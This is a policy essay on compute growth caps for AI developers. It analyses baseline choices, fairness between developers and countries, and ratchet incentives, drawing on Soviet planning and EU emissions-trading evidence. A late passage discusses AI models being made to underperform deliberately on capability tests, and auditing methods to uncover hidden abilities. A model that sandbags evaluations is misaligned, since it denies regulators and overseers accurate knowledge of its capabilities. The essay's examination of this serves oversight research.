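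Under the own-history rule, newcomers receive nothing unless the regulator keeps a reserve for them. Under the leader-based rule, each newcomer gets the full limit, so a fourth developer would raise the total in the example from 450 units to 600. Equal shares keep the total fixed at 270 units, but a fourth developer would reduce each share from 90 units to 67.5. C could exploit this by splitting into two companies, which would raise its combined allowance from 90 units to 135 and reduce A's and B's to 67.5 each.

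The HFC quotas suggest that some companies would try to claim more than one share. A regulator should count companies under common ownership as one developer, and require evidence of serious AI work before it gives anyone a share. A fixed technical threshold would soon admit too many companies. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One developer may account for several of those models, but the number of eligible companies would probably still rise quickly.

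### Fairness to leaders and followers

A could fairly object to the equal-share rule because it has paid for its chips and built services that people rely on, yet it would have to cut its compute use while C grew. Kaplow's argument against protecting past investments weakens this objection, but A's customers would also bear some of the burden if the cap covered the compute that serves them.

B and C could reply that the own-history rule rewards the developers who raced hardest. A company that paused training for safety, as OpenAI did in 2026, would get a lower baseline if the pause fell within the window. A leader's influence on the industry's safety practices is a weak reason to guarantee anyone the lead, since Amodei concedes that a developer who is behind can also have some of that influence.

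Neither baseline is clearly safer. Equal shares would cut the largest developer's allowance from 150 units to 90, which should slow the development of the most capable models. They would also triple C's allowance, so more companies might soon be able to build a dangerous model. The choice depends on whether the main danger is how far the leader gets or how many developers get close behind.

A common formula is also harder for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project sees one advantage in limits on how companies divide their compute over individual risk assessments, because a government can't easily use a rule that treats every company equally to punish one it dislikes. Baselines based on each developer's own history would require many individual decisions about failed data centres, mergers and missing records, and each would be an opportunity for favouritism.

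A regulator could compromise, as Medicare did, by mixing individual and industry-wide baselines. If half of each allowance came from the developer's own history and half from equal shares, A would get 120 units, B 90 and C 60. A could still grow by 20%, and C could triple. If the baseline window were still open, A would gain 20 units by inflating its baseline by 20, which is less than under own history alone but still a lot. If the window were closed, A would gain nothing, so the regulator could choose the mix purely for fairness and safety. I think it is better to close the window first and then choose the mix, since an industry-wide average across so few developers is poor protection against inflation.

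### Fairness between countries

The same dispute would be sharper between countries. In the earlier example, a leading country used 100 units and a follower used 10. If each could grow 50% from its own past use, their caps would be 150 and 15. Splitting the same total equally would give each 82.5, so the leader would have to cut its use by 17.5% while the follower could grow to more than eight times its current use. Equal shares per country would also give a tiny state as much as China, while dividing by population would give India several times as much as the United States.

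American supporters of pacing don't want to give up their country's lead. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first, and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments if they can verify it. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Under a common limit, the United States would therefore eventually lose its lead if China could get enough chips to reach that limit.

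China would have a strong objection to an own-history rule. US export controls have restricted which chips its companies can buy, so its past use is lower than it would otherwise have been. The rule would turn a trade restriction that a later president could lift into a permanent part of an international agreement. CNAS expected anyone denied better hardware to fall further behind in capability.

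A common limit would be easier for the United States to accept while the controls last, since Chinese developers would struggle to reach it. But Chinese negotiators would know that and probably ask for more chips in exchange for signing.

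## Predicting behaviour when past use sets future limits

Even a well-chosen baseline only sets a cap's starting point. If the regulator then revises each developer's allowance according to how much compute it used, developers have a reason to use more in every year of the cap. Economists first studied this problem in Soviet factories, where managers had a reason to produce less because high output raised their future targets.

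A Soviet factory manager had an output target and earned a bonus for meeting it. Planners often set the next target "from the achieved level", meaning that they added something to the last result. Suppose a factory had a target of 100 tonnes of steel, could make 120, and expected planners to add 5 tonnes to whatever it made. If it made 120, next year's target would be 125, which it couldn't reach. If it made 102, the manager would still get the bonus, and next year's target would be an easy 107.

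### Evidence from Soviet factories

One of the main sources on these managers is a 1957 book by the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy. Bhaskar (2014) cites the book on how planners raised a factory's target after the factory met or exceeded the previous one, which gave the manager less reason to make an effort.

The bonus rules added to the problem. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) reports Berliner's finding that missing a monthly target by one percentage point cost a director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Managers therefore had a much stronger reason to reach the target than to exceed it. Hidden capacity also protected them when supplies failed to arrive, so they might have kept some in reserve even if targets had never risen.

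Emigrants' accounts have limits. Harrison points out that the authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, and that these people often knew about events second-hand.

The Soviet archives, which opened in the early 1990s, broadly support the emigrants' accounts. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of the archival research, Gregory and Harrison (2005) explain that planners got most of their information from producers, who had reasons to understate what they could make and exaggerate what they needed. In one exchange, an official told the minister of heavy industry that factories had fulfilled 102% of their plans with only 40% of the supplies they had requested. The year before, they had fulfilled 103%, also with 40%.

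The factories had clearly asked for far more than they needed. We would also expect results just above 100% if managers stopped once they had met the target, but a manager who fell short and lied would have reported a similar figure. Lying was common enough that Russian had a word, *pripiski*, for the fictional goods that managers added to their reports. Party investigators confirmed 88 cases of this fraud between 1943 and 1962 in the records Harrison studied, and many others probably escaped notice.

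None of this work measures how much output managers held back. The archives may never show it, because factories did not have to report output they chose not to produce. The Soviet case is good evidence that managers understood the incentive, but weak evidence of how much they responded to it.

### How a rising target shrinks a bonus

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice between a bigger reward now and harder targets later. In a simple version, the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target, and the planner adds a fraction *k* of any over-fulfilment to the next target:

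next target = this target + *k* × (output − this target)

Suppose the bonus is 100 rubles a tonne and *k* is 0.5. An extra tonne this year earns 100 rubles, but it raises next year's target by half a tonne, which costs the manager 50 rubles if next year's output stays the same. Half of that increase carries over into the target for the year after, which is a quarter of a tonne higher, and so on. If the manager discounts the future at a rate *r*, these losses are worth:

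*b* × [*k*/(1 + *r*) + *k*(1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*)^2 + *k*(1 − *k*)^2/(1 + *r*)^3 + ...] = *b* × *k*/(*r* + *k*)

Subtracting them from the original bonus leaves:

effective bonus = *b* × *r*/(*r* + *k*)

With *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the later losses are worth 83 rubles, so the manager's net gain from the extra tonne is only 17 rubles. If each further tonne takes one ruble's worth more effort than the last, the manager makes 17 tonnes above the minimum-effort level instead of 100.

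The calculation assumes that later output stays the same. This is reasonable because a higher target reduces the manager's pay by the same amount however much the factory makes next year, so it doesn't change how much is worth making. The total reduction is also finite, because *r* is positive and *k* is between 0 and 1.

A manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to hold back, because a successor will have to meet the higher targets. With a 50% chance of leaving each year, the effective bonus in the example rises from 17 rubles to 71.

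Some Soviet officials seem to have ignored later targets almost completely. Harrison retells the story of Aleksei Larionov, party chief of Riazan province, who made ambitious promises when Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign in December 1958 to match American meat consumption. Farms slaughtered large numbers of animals, and officials counted some deliveries twice and others before they happened. Larionov won Khrushchev's public support, but he couldn't keep up the deliveries and shot himself when the scandal broke in 1961. An AI developer that urgently needs to impress investors might also care much more about this year's results than about later limits.

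### Planners who can't promise to ignore what they learn

The manager in this simple model knows the formula, but real Soviet managers couldn't look up *k* and had to predict what planners would conclude from a good year. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, studied government files from the 1930s, including those of the two largest industrial ministries. They found that planning was largely a negotiation, and that each year's instructions set off a new round of bargaining, even over the procedure. According to Gregory and Harrison, superiors could also change a plan after issuing it.

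*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is productive or weak, though the factory does. The planner offers pay terms for one year, observes the output, then sets the terms for a second year. The planner can't promise in advance to ignore what the first year reveals. If high output shows that a factory is productive, the planner sets second-year terms that just cover its costs. A productive factory may therefore hold its first-year output down to the level of a weak one.

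Their worked example can show when a factory profits from hiding its productivity. Suppose the bonus is 10 rubles a unit, and that a productive factory would earn the most this year by making 20 units and a weak one by making 10. If the productive factory makes only 10, it gives up 25 rubles of this year's profit. But if the planner then mistakes it for a weak one and offers the same bonus again, it earns 50 rubles next year instead of nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, those 50 rubles are worth 45 today, more than the 25 it gave up.

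The planner could make hiding more expensive by raising the first-year bonus, since the factory then loses more on each unit it doesn't make. In this example, the bonus would have to rise to about 13.4 rubles before a productive factory always revealed itself. At lower bonuses, a productive factory might hide always or only sometimes. Freixas and colleagues also find cases where the planner does best by offering terms that only a productive factory would accept. A weak factory then shuts down for the first year, but the planner learns which kind of factory it is.

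Laffont and Tirole (1988) allow for a continuous range instead of only two ability levels. Agents with different abilities are then more likely to behave alike, so the planner learns less from watching them.

The planner would do better by committing to a rule in advance, but Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might not commit. A later planner may not feel bound by the promise, a detailed long-term rule takes a lot of work to write, and unforeseen information may arrive. All of these apply to an AI regulator. A legislature could promise in 2027 never to reduce allowances because a developer hadn't used them, then break the promise in 2029 after a serious accident, perhaps rightly. Developers who foresaw this might use up their allowances even under a formula that ignored past use.

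Gregory and Harrison describe a similar loss of trust in the Soviet Union, where enterprises saw little point in finding savings that their superiors could confiscate. In their account, enterprises thought it better to "go on hoarding, concealing, and bargaining."

### Why a cap reverses the incentive

The manager has to meet the target and therefore wants the next one to be low, whereas a developer can use only what its allowance permits and therefore wants the next one to be high. If the authorities base next year's figure on this year's, the manager has a reason to produce less and the developer has a reason to use more.

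Soviet factories faced both incentives, because they also depended on the state for scarce supplies. In the 1930s, according to Gregory and Harrison, applicants for motor vehicles expected each year's allocation to start from the previous year's. Demand was almost unlimited at first, and in 1933 one vehicle maker asked to keep its entire year's output. The authorities filled 15% of orders in 1932 but almost 90% by early 1937, both because supply had grown and because applicants had learned to ask for roughly what they could expect to get. Because expectations settled around the first allocations, early mistakes could last for years.

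Vehicle allocation is the closest Soviet parallel to an AI growth cap, but it isn't very close. A factory's next allocation depended on how many vehicles it had received, not on how much it drove them. The records therefore show exaggerated requests, but they don't show factories wasting supplies to protect the next year's share.

To see what a developer would do, suppose the regulator sets each new allowance by giving some weight to this year's allowance, *A*, and some to this year's use, *U*:

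next allowance = *G* × [(1 − *k*) × *A* + *k* × *U*]

*G* is the permitted growth factor, and *k* is now the weight on use. If *k* is 0, the cap has a fixed baseline and extra use after the start earns nothing. Since a developer can't legally use more than its allowance, the formula can also be written as:

next allowance = *G* × [*A* − *k* × (*A* − *U*)]

In other words, the regulator takes away a fraction *k* of whatever the developer left unused, and then applies the permitted growth.

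The first section described a developer with an allowance of 150 units and useful work for only 120. With *G* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, it would get 202.5 units next year if it left 30 units unused, and 225 if it used the full allowance. Each extra unit it uses this year therefore adds 0.75 units to next year's allowance.

The effect continues after that. Suppose the developer's own use in later years stays the same, and it sells the extra allowances for *v* each. The additional 0.75 units next year then raise the following allowance by 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56 units. The gain in each year is *G*(1 − *k*) times the gain in the year before. With a discount factor *d*, the total value of using one more unit today is:

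*v* × *kdG* × [1 + *dG*(1 − *k*) + (*dG*(1 − *k*))^2 + ...] = *v* × *kdG* / (1 − *dG*(1 − *k*))

With *d* = 0.9, *G* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, this is 0.675*v*/0.325, or about 2.1*v*. A cap that lasted only five more years would give 1.8*v*, so most of the gain comes in those five years.

The sum converges only if *dG*(1 − *k*) is less than 1. It is 0.675 in this example, and with the same discount factor and growth, the sum converges only if *k* is above about 0.26. With a smaller *k*, each year adds more than the one before, and the total depends on how long the cap lasts. If *k* is 0.2, an extra unit is worth 1.6*v* over five years and 3.9*v* over ten. Giving less weight to recent use therefore doesn't always weaken the incentive much, because the developer loses less next year for each unused unit, but the loss fades more slowly or even grows.

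In the earlier dollar example, a unit of compute cost $1 million to run and permission to use one more was worth $400,000. Using an extra unit brings later allowances worth 2.1*v*, or about $830,000, so the developer profits from any job worth more than about $170,000. If *v* were above roughly $480,000, the developer could profit from running a job with no value.

The rule also discourages saving compute. A developer that does the same work with one less unit saves $1 million but loses later allowances worth $830,000. It keeps only 17% of the saving, the same share that the Soviet manager kept of the bonus.

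### When later use follows the allowance

The 2.1*v* figure makes most sense if developers can sell allowances. If they can't, an extra allowance has value only when the developer uses it, and that use then raises the next allowance too. The gain from today's extra unit therefore grows by the full factor *G* each year, instead of *G*(1 − *k*). For a developer that uses every later allowance in full, under a cap with *T* years left, the value is:

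*v* × *k* × [*dG* + (*dG*)^2 + ... + (*dG*)^*T*]

The sum in brackets is the same as in the fixed-baseline formula. With *dG* at 1.35, it keeps growing as the cap gets longer. Over five years it comes to 6.7*v*, or about $2.7 million for a unit that costs $1 million to run, so a developer in this position would profit from running chips on worthless jobs.

The difference between the two cases is easiest to see in what the developer loses by leaving 30 of its 150 units unused for one year:

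| Years after the idle year | Allowance lost if later use stays the same | Allowance lost if the developer uses every later allowance in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 113.9 |

In the last column, one quiet year reduces every later allowance by 10%.

If allowances can't be sold, this incentive affects only developers that have spare allowance now and expect to run short later. A developer already using its full allowance has no room to use more, and one that never expects to need its full allowance gains nothing from a larger one. The developers most likely to waste compute are therefore those in a temporary lull, for example between two large training runs or after a data centre has failed.

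A pause for safety would also count as a lull. If a developer that normally used its full allowance stopped all work covered by the cap for three months, it would leave a quarter of that year's allowance unused. With *k* = 0.5, it would lose 12.5% of every later allowance. To avoid this, the developer might run pointless jobs during the pause or decide not to pause. Under such a rule, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 would have reduced its later allowances.

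The extra use can't push a developer above its allowance, so it does less damage than inflating the baseline before a cap begins. But a regulator that expected developers to leave a fifth of their allowances unused would see more capabilities work than it planned for. The usage figures would also become less informative, because a developer that needed 120 units and one that needed 150 would both report 150, much as factories of different abilities behave alike in Laffont and Tirole's model.

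### Experiments and company bonuses

No experiment appears to have tested how people behave under a growth cap, but several studies have tested for the Soviet version of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back.

For *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The firms didn't know the workers' abilities and, according to a 2008 version of the paper, couldn't make binding contracts for more than one period. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition, but it nearly disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition in the labour market, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

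Each result has a plausible explanation. If firms compete for workers, an able worker can leave an employer who cuts pay, so revealing ability is less risky. If workers compete for jobs, a worker who hides their ability may lose the job to someone else.

AI developers compete fiercely, so one that held back its progress could lose customers to a rival. But a developer can't easily choose a different regulator unless it moves to another country, and even then a large market might apply its rules to foreign companies. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect AI developers to hold back less, but it doesn't show that competition would stop them from using up their allowances. Competition could even encourage them to do so, because a developer with a shrinking allowance would fall behind its rivals.

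Evidence from company bonuses is also mixed. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024), which draws on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised managers' targets after good results. But good performance in one year was associated with targets that managers considered easier the next year, so the study rejected the ratchet effect.

Suppose a business improves permanently, so that it can earn $110 million a year instead of $100 million. If the company raises the manager's target from $100 million to only $105 million, the target is higher but easier to meet, and the manager has no reason to regret the good year. This pattern of raising targets by only part of the improvement was stronger where companies could make more credible long-term commitments. That fits Freixas and colleagues' argument that the problem arises largely because the planner can't make a binding promise.

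Companies don't always raise targets after success, either. Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, in *Earnings targets and annual bonus incentives*, found that highly profitable companies often lowered their managers' earnings targets after a miss but rarely raised them. Companies with low profits often raised targets after managers met them but rarely lowered them. In terms of the earlier formula, *k* depended on the company's profits and on whether the manager had beaten the target or missed it.

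These studies suggest that not every updating rule changes behaviour as much as the formulas predict. Managers and their employers usually want to keep working together, and an employer that punishes success may lose its best people. A regulator has less to lose from disappointing one developer. The developer also knows how a published formula will treat unused compute, so the response to a mechanical rule could be stronger than in the company surveys.

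### When a developer would hold back

The Soviet incentive could return under an AI cap if regulators responded to fast progress by tightening the rules. Developers would then want to look slow, and the AI Futures Project expects that some companies might do this by deliberately underperforming in tests.

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 100 units, which the cap lets grow by 50% a year for five years. If its next model looked like a big advance, the regulator might cut the permitted growth to 30% a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the developer would then lose allowances worth about 520*v*, or $209 million in the dollar example. If releasing the model raised the chance of this cut by 10 percentage points, the release would have an expected cost of about $21 million, a fifth of what the developer would spend to run 100 units for a year. The developer would have a reason to delay the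 release if waiting would reduce its profit by less than $21 million.

A developer would have less incentive to hold back an advance if the regulator tightened the cap for everyone. Its rivals would lose allowances too, so it would keep its market position. It also couldn't prevent the cut by itself, because a rival might release an equally impressive model a month later. If the regulator tightened the limit only for the developer that made the advance, that developer alone would lose allowances and would fall behind the others.

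Freixas and colleagues mention a related problem in the regulation of car emissions, which D. Yao had analysed in 1982. A carmaker that quickly meets a demanding standard gives the regulator evidence that a stricter one is feasible. Similarly, if regulators lowered compute limits whenever training became more efficient, an AI developer that discovered a more efficient method would have a reason to keep it secret.

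A Soviet factory that held back produced less steel, which the planner didn't want. An AI regulator might welcome developers doing less capabilities research to avoid a tighter limit, since the cap is meant to slow AI down. The danger is that they would do the same research and conceal the results, for example by using their best models internally and releasing weaker ones. The regulator would then know less about the most capable systems while relying on tests of them to set the limits.

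A cap could create both incentives if the regulator raised allowances for developers that used more compute and tightened them for developers whose models improved quickly. Developers would then have a reason to use their full allowance while showing as little improvement as possible. Running pointless jobs would serve both aims, but so would doing useful research in secret, which would also give the developer a better model.

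## Choosing the rule that updates allowances

A developer has a reason to waste compute only if its use affects its later allowances. A regulator could remove that reason by publishing every allowance years in advance and never revising them, but AI changes so fast that those figures could be badly wrong within months. There are five main ways of dealing with this problem:

- Under a fixed path, the law sets every year's allowance before the cap begins.
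- Under a rolling average, the regulator multiplies a developer's average use over the last few years by the permitted growth factor.
- Under a long lag, the regulator starts from the developer's use several years ago and scales it up for the growth permitted since then.
- An outside measurement changes every developer's allowance according to something that no developer controls alone, such as how quickly algorithms are improving.
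- Under regulator discretion, officials look at all the evidence and decide.

The next table assumes permitted growth of 50% a year and a discount factor of 0.9. As before, *v* is the value of one unit of allowance.

| Rule | What one more unit of use earns | Response to faster algorithms | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | Nothing | None | The legislature |
| Three-year rolling average | 1.2*v* | None, unless developers choose to use less compute | Whoever sets the formula |
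| Five-year lag | 4.5*v* | None for five years | Whoever sets the formula |
| Outside measurement | Nothing directly | Automatic | Whoever defines the measurement |
| Discretion | Depends on what the developer expects | As fast as officials can act | The regulator |

Under the rolling average, an extra unit of use raises the three-year average by a third of a unit, so each of the next three allowances rises by half a unit. If the developer can't sell allowances and uses every later one in full, the extra use also raises later averages, and the gain over five years is 3.6*v*.

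The figure for the long lag is surprisingly high because the regulator has to scale up old figures to keep them useful. Five years of 50% annual growth turns one unit into 7.6, and discounting only reduces this to 4.5. A lag therefore weakens the incentive only if developers discount the future heavily or doubt that the rule will last. If they saw a 70% chance each year that it would survive to the next, the gain would fall to about 0.75*v*.

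Under discretion, a developer has to guess how officials will interpret its behaviour. In the previous section, an extra unit was worth 2.1*v* when the regulator gave recent use half the weight every year. If the developer sees an even chance that officials will treat heavy use as a sign of need and apply that same weighting, an extra unit is worth about 1*v*. If it expects them to treat heavy use as a sign of danger, it has a reason to use less.

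Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005) explain in *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency* that most US emissions trading programmes gave large emitters allowances based on a historical baseline for up to thirty years. European governments, by contrast, allocated allowances for three years and then again for five, which gave companies a reason to change how they ran their plants and what they built.

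### A developer with more allowance than it needs

Suppose developer A used 100 units in each of the three years before the cap. A fixed path gives it 150 units in the first year and 225 in the second, but it needs only 80% of that, or 120 units and then 180. Under a rolling average, its second allowance depends on what it does in the first year:

| | Fixed path | Rolling average, A uses what it needs | Rolling average, A uses everything |
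|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance in year 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Use in year 1 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Allowance in year 2 | 225 | 160 | 175 |
| Need in year 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Shortfall in year 2 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Under the fixed path, A leaves 30 units unused in the first year and loses nothing. Under the rolling average, A can use those 30 units on worthless jobs to reduce its second-year shortfall by 15 units and raise its third-year allowance from 190 units to 212.5. In the earlier dollar example, each wasted unit costs $1 million to run, but 3.6*v* is worth about $1.4 million, so A should waste all 30.

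The rolling average also slows growth more than the regulator may intend, because it includes years when A was smaller. Even if A uses its full allowance every year, its growth settles at about 23% a year instead of 50%. To restore 50% growth, the regulator would have to multiply the average by 2.13 instead of 1.5, which would also make each extra unit of use more valuable.

### Theory from emissions trading

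Updating does less harm in some emissions markets than these figures suggest. Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, study a closed market, where firms trade only with each other and their decisions affect the permit price. They find that the best rule can give each firm permits in proportion to its earlier emissions, plus an amount that doesn't depend on its decisions.

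To see why, suppose each tonne a firm emits today brings it future permits worth €5. Every firm is then willing to pay €5 more for a permit today, so the price rises by €5 and cancels the reward. Total emissions stay at the cap, and the firms that can cut most cheaply still make the cuts. In a small open market, outsiders set the price, so the reward encourages firms to emit more. Lange and Böhringer conclude that permits in such a market should not depend on a firm's earlier decisions.

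Updating can distort prices even in a closed market. Rosendahl (2008), in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*, notes that the result depends on every firm facing the same allocation rule, and shows that it can fail if the cost of cutting emissions rises too fast. Simulations in an earlier version, *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, suggest that the permit price would probably be several times the cost of cutting one more tonne, unless governments auctioned many of the permits or gave them out in fixed amounts.

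The price could get so high because using a permit now earns a firm part of another permit later. Suppose each permit used today earns 0.8 of a permit next year, the price stays constant and the discount factor is 0.95. Using a permit then returns 76% of its price, so a firm that could cut a tonne of emissions for €10 would pay up to €10/0.24, or about €42, for a permit. If the government gave out half the permits in fixed amounts, so that using one earned only 0.4 of a permit, the price would fall to about €16.

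Updating may matter less for which firms enter or leave a market. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, from Statistics Norway, compares updated and permanent baselines and finds that they work in surprisingly similar ways.

In theory, updating allowances is fairly harmless in a closed emissions market because the total is fixed, so a firm that earns more permits takes them from others. An AI growth cap based on each developer's own use would have no fixed total. When A burns 30 units to protect its allowance, it raises the total compute the industry may use later. The regulator could fix the industry's total and let developers trade, but with only a few developers, one might be able to influence the price.

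Trading has another weakness if the regulator often revises allowances. *Trading for the Future*, by Harstad and Eskeland, models firms that expect the government to give more permits to those that seem to need them. Firms buy extra permits to look needy, which pushes the price above the cost of cutting emissions. If pollution does great harm and the government intervenes often, banning trade works better. In an earlier version of the paper, a ban is also more attractive when firms are similar.

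A might therefore waste its 30 spare units rather than sell them, because a sale would suggest that it could manage with less. Selling would work only if A trusted the regulator not to cut its future allowance in response.

### Cement plants that produced more to keep their allowances

The clearest measurements of companies responding to an updating rule come from European cement plants. From 2013, the EU gave each plant free carbon allowances based on its historical output, but reduced them if its output in the previous year had fallen too far:

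| Output in the previous year, as a share of historical output | Share of free allowances the plant received |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to 50% | 50% |
| 10% to 25% | 25% |
| Below 10% | None |

The EU wanted to stop nearly idle plants from profiting from allowances they didn't need. But a plant just below 50% of its historical output could double its allocation by producing a little more. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2014), in *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds*, describe a plant that historically made a million tonnes a year of clinker, the intermediate product responsible for most of cement's emissions. Because demand has fallen, it would now make only 400,000 tonnes.

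At €9 per tonne of CO2, the plant keeps allowances worth €3.25 million if it makes another 100,000 tonnes of clinker. It needs €0.72 million of allowances to cover the extra emissions, so it gains €2.53 million. It would profit overall even if it lost as much as €25 on each extra tonne.

Branger and colleagues studied the 2012 output of 246 clinker plants, which determined the plants' first allocations under the rule. They estimated output from emissions because companies don't publish production for each plant. They used the 2013 allocations to identify which plants had fallen below a threshold. To estimate what each plant would have produced without the rule, they used the historical relationship between its output and regional cement consumption, and adjusted for the plant's own characteristics.

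They estimate that the rule led plants to make an extra 5.8 million tonnes of clinker and emit 5.2 million more tonnes of CO2, about 5% of the sector's emissions. Almost all of this came from countries where cement demand had collapsed. Output was 21% higher than predicted in Spain and 42% higher in Greece. In low-demand countries, the rule should have cut allocations at 42 plants, but it cut them at only 20.

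The companies found several ways to reach the thresholds. One Greek company raised one plant from 34% to 49% of its historical emissions while reducing another from 77% to 66%. Plants passed the 50% output threshold at about 45% of historical emissions. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.6 million tonnes in 2011 to 5.9 million in 2012, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Companies also used more clinker in their cement in place of cheaper, less polluting materials.

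The estimate depends heavily on the prediction of what plants would otherwise have produced. Exports, for example, would have risen anyway as demand at home fell. But plants bunched at the 25% and 50% thresholds, and the prediction shows no bunching there. Cement executives also confirmed the practice in interviews for an earlier study that three of the four researchers worked on.

The thresholds saved far fewer allowances than the EU might have expected:

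| Rule | Free allowances for cement plants (millions) |
|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had responded | 127.4 |
| Thresholds, as plants actually responded | 138.1 |
| Allocation proportional to current output | 98.6 |

In the published version, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015) raise the estimate of extra clinker to 6.4 million tonnes. They find that the thresholds reduced free allocation by 4%, while a proportional rule would have reduced it by 32%.

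Companies gained less from this than the extra output might suggest. At 2012 carbon prices, the profit from surplus allowances was €272 million, compared with €228 million if no plant had responded. The €44 million difference is less than €8 per extra tonne of clinker, before subtracting the cost of getting rid of it. Moving a tonne 100 kilometres by road cost more than this gain. Some plants must have had cheaper options, or part of the estimated excess had other causes.

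### Thresholds and proportional rules in an AI cap

An AI regulator might adopt a similar threshold to stop developers from holding allowances they don't need. Suppose a developer loses a quarter of next year's allowance if it uses less than 75% of this year's. Its allowance this year is 150 units and it has useful work for 105, so it is 7.5 units short of the threshold. Using another 7.5 units on worthless jobs costs $7.5 million, but lets the developer keep 56 units next year, worth about $20 million today.

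A developer could also adapt the cement companies' methods. If the threshold applied to each subsidiary, the developer could move work between them, though the regulator could prevent this by measuring the whole company. Or the developer could choose a less efficient training method, much as cement companies used more clinker than they needed. The regulator would struggle to distinguish this from an honest technical choice.

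More thresholds might not help. Branger and colleagues warn that adding steps at 60% and 70% could lead more plants to increase output, including in years of fairly normal demand. In a policy summary, they recommend abandoning thresholds for cement and allocating allowances in proportion to actual output until full auctions become possible, along with carbon charges on imports.

That recommendation doesn't carry over to AI. The EU wants to limit emissions, not cement production, so it can reward a plant for making cement and still charge it for the carbon. An AI growth cap limits compute itself, so giving allowances in proportion to recent compute would reward developers for the activity the cap restricts. It would also give every developer, not just those near a threshold, a reason to use more compute.

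### Adjusting for better algorithms

A path that nobody revises has no ratchet effect, but its consequences depend on how fast algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms become 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. If compute also grows by 50% a year, a developer could get the equivalent of 3 to 9 times as much compute each year. A sudden discovery that made training ten times as efficient would be equivalent to almost six years of permitted growth.

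The regulator could commit to a formula instead of a list of numbers. For example, it might aim for compute and algorithms together to improve threefold each year:

growth factor for compute = 3 / yearly gain from algorithms

Developers are allowed to use 50% more compute if algorithms become twice as efficient, and the same amount as before if algorithms become three times as efficient. A developer's extra use doesn't change its own allowance, and the formula has no thresholds to aim for.

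The gain is hard to measure. At the top of the same range, a sixfold gain, the formula would cut compute by half, so the current uncertainty covers everything from a large increase to a large cut. The regulator could limit the change to, say, 20% a year, but then the formula would respond slowly when it mattered most. Developers would have a reason to hide efficient methods, so the regulator could measure progress from models whose training methods are public, though these may be months behind the best private models.

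In its August 2026 plan, the AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities directly and using the results to adjust compute shares. It suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, along with private tests that would be harder to game. Using more compute would not earn a developer a larger share later, and may lead to a tighter limit if it produces a better model.

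The group suggests two ways to catch companies that make their models underperform on purpose. Auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks to reveal hidden abilities, and they could use AI to review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly. These checks should make crude deception risky. They would work less well against a company that postponed an improvement until after a review, because the model would have no hidden ability to find.

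The group also argues that a constant limit on research compute provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research. This is a good reason to update a cap even if updating it creates some bad incentives.

Some rules tighten without revision when progress speeds up. One is the group's proposal to let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. If capability, on some measure, doubled every year, a nine-month-old model would be about 60% as capable as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, the older model would be only an eighth as capable. A regulator could combine such a rule with a fixed path for compute.

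The group's preferred long-term system relies most on discretion. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. The group admits that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could misuse the system.

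### Quarterly reviews in California

Focal News's first account of Senator Becker's bill describes quarterly reviews, which would be far more frequent than those in the emissions markets. A lab would gain nothing from using more compute if every covered lab faced the same limit.

But if California's Office of Emergency Services based each lab's limit on that lab's own use, quarterly revision would greatly increase the penalty for a short interruption. Under the annual rule in the previous section, a lab that stopped for three months lost 12.5% of every later allowance. With quarterly revision, it would lose 50%, because it would have used nothing for a whole period.

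Even a common limit could cause a small rush every quarter. A lab that expected a tighter limit in April would have a reason to move work into March. But frequent reviews allow smaller changes, and each change should give labs less reason to hurry.

The second account by Focal News describes a slower process, in which findings by lawmakers would trigger the office's powers. The findings might first lead to talks with companies about alternatives. The office could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate research, delay internal use of new models, or require companies to use part of their compute to reduce risks. The slower process would make sudden changes less likely, but it would give companies time to influence the findings or bring work forward.

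### Relaxing an international limit

An international agreement would be harder to revise, because governments would have to agree on each change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when countries should relax a ceiling on the compute used to train a model. The eight sets of treaties Finke surveys, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, contain no specific test for when the whole agreement has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave early.

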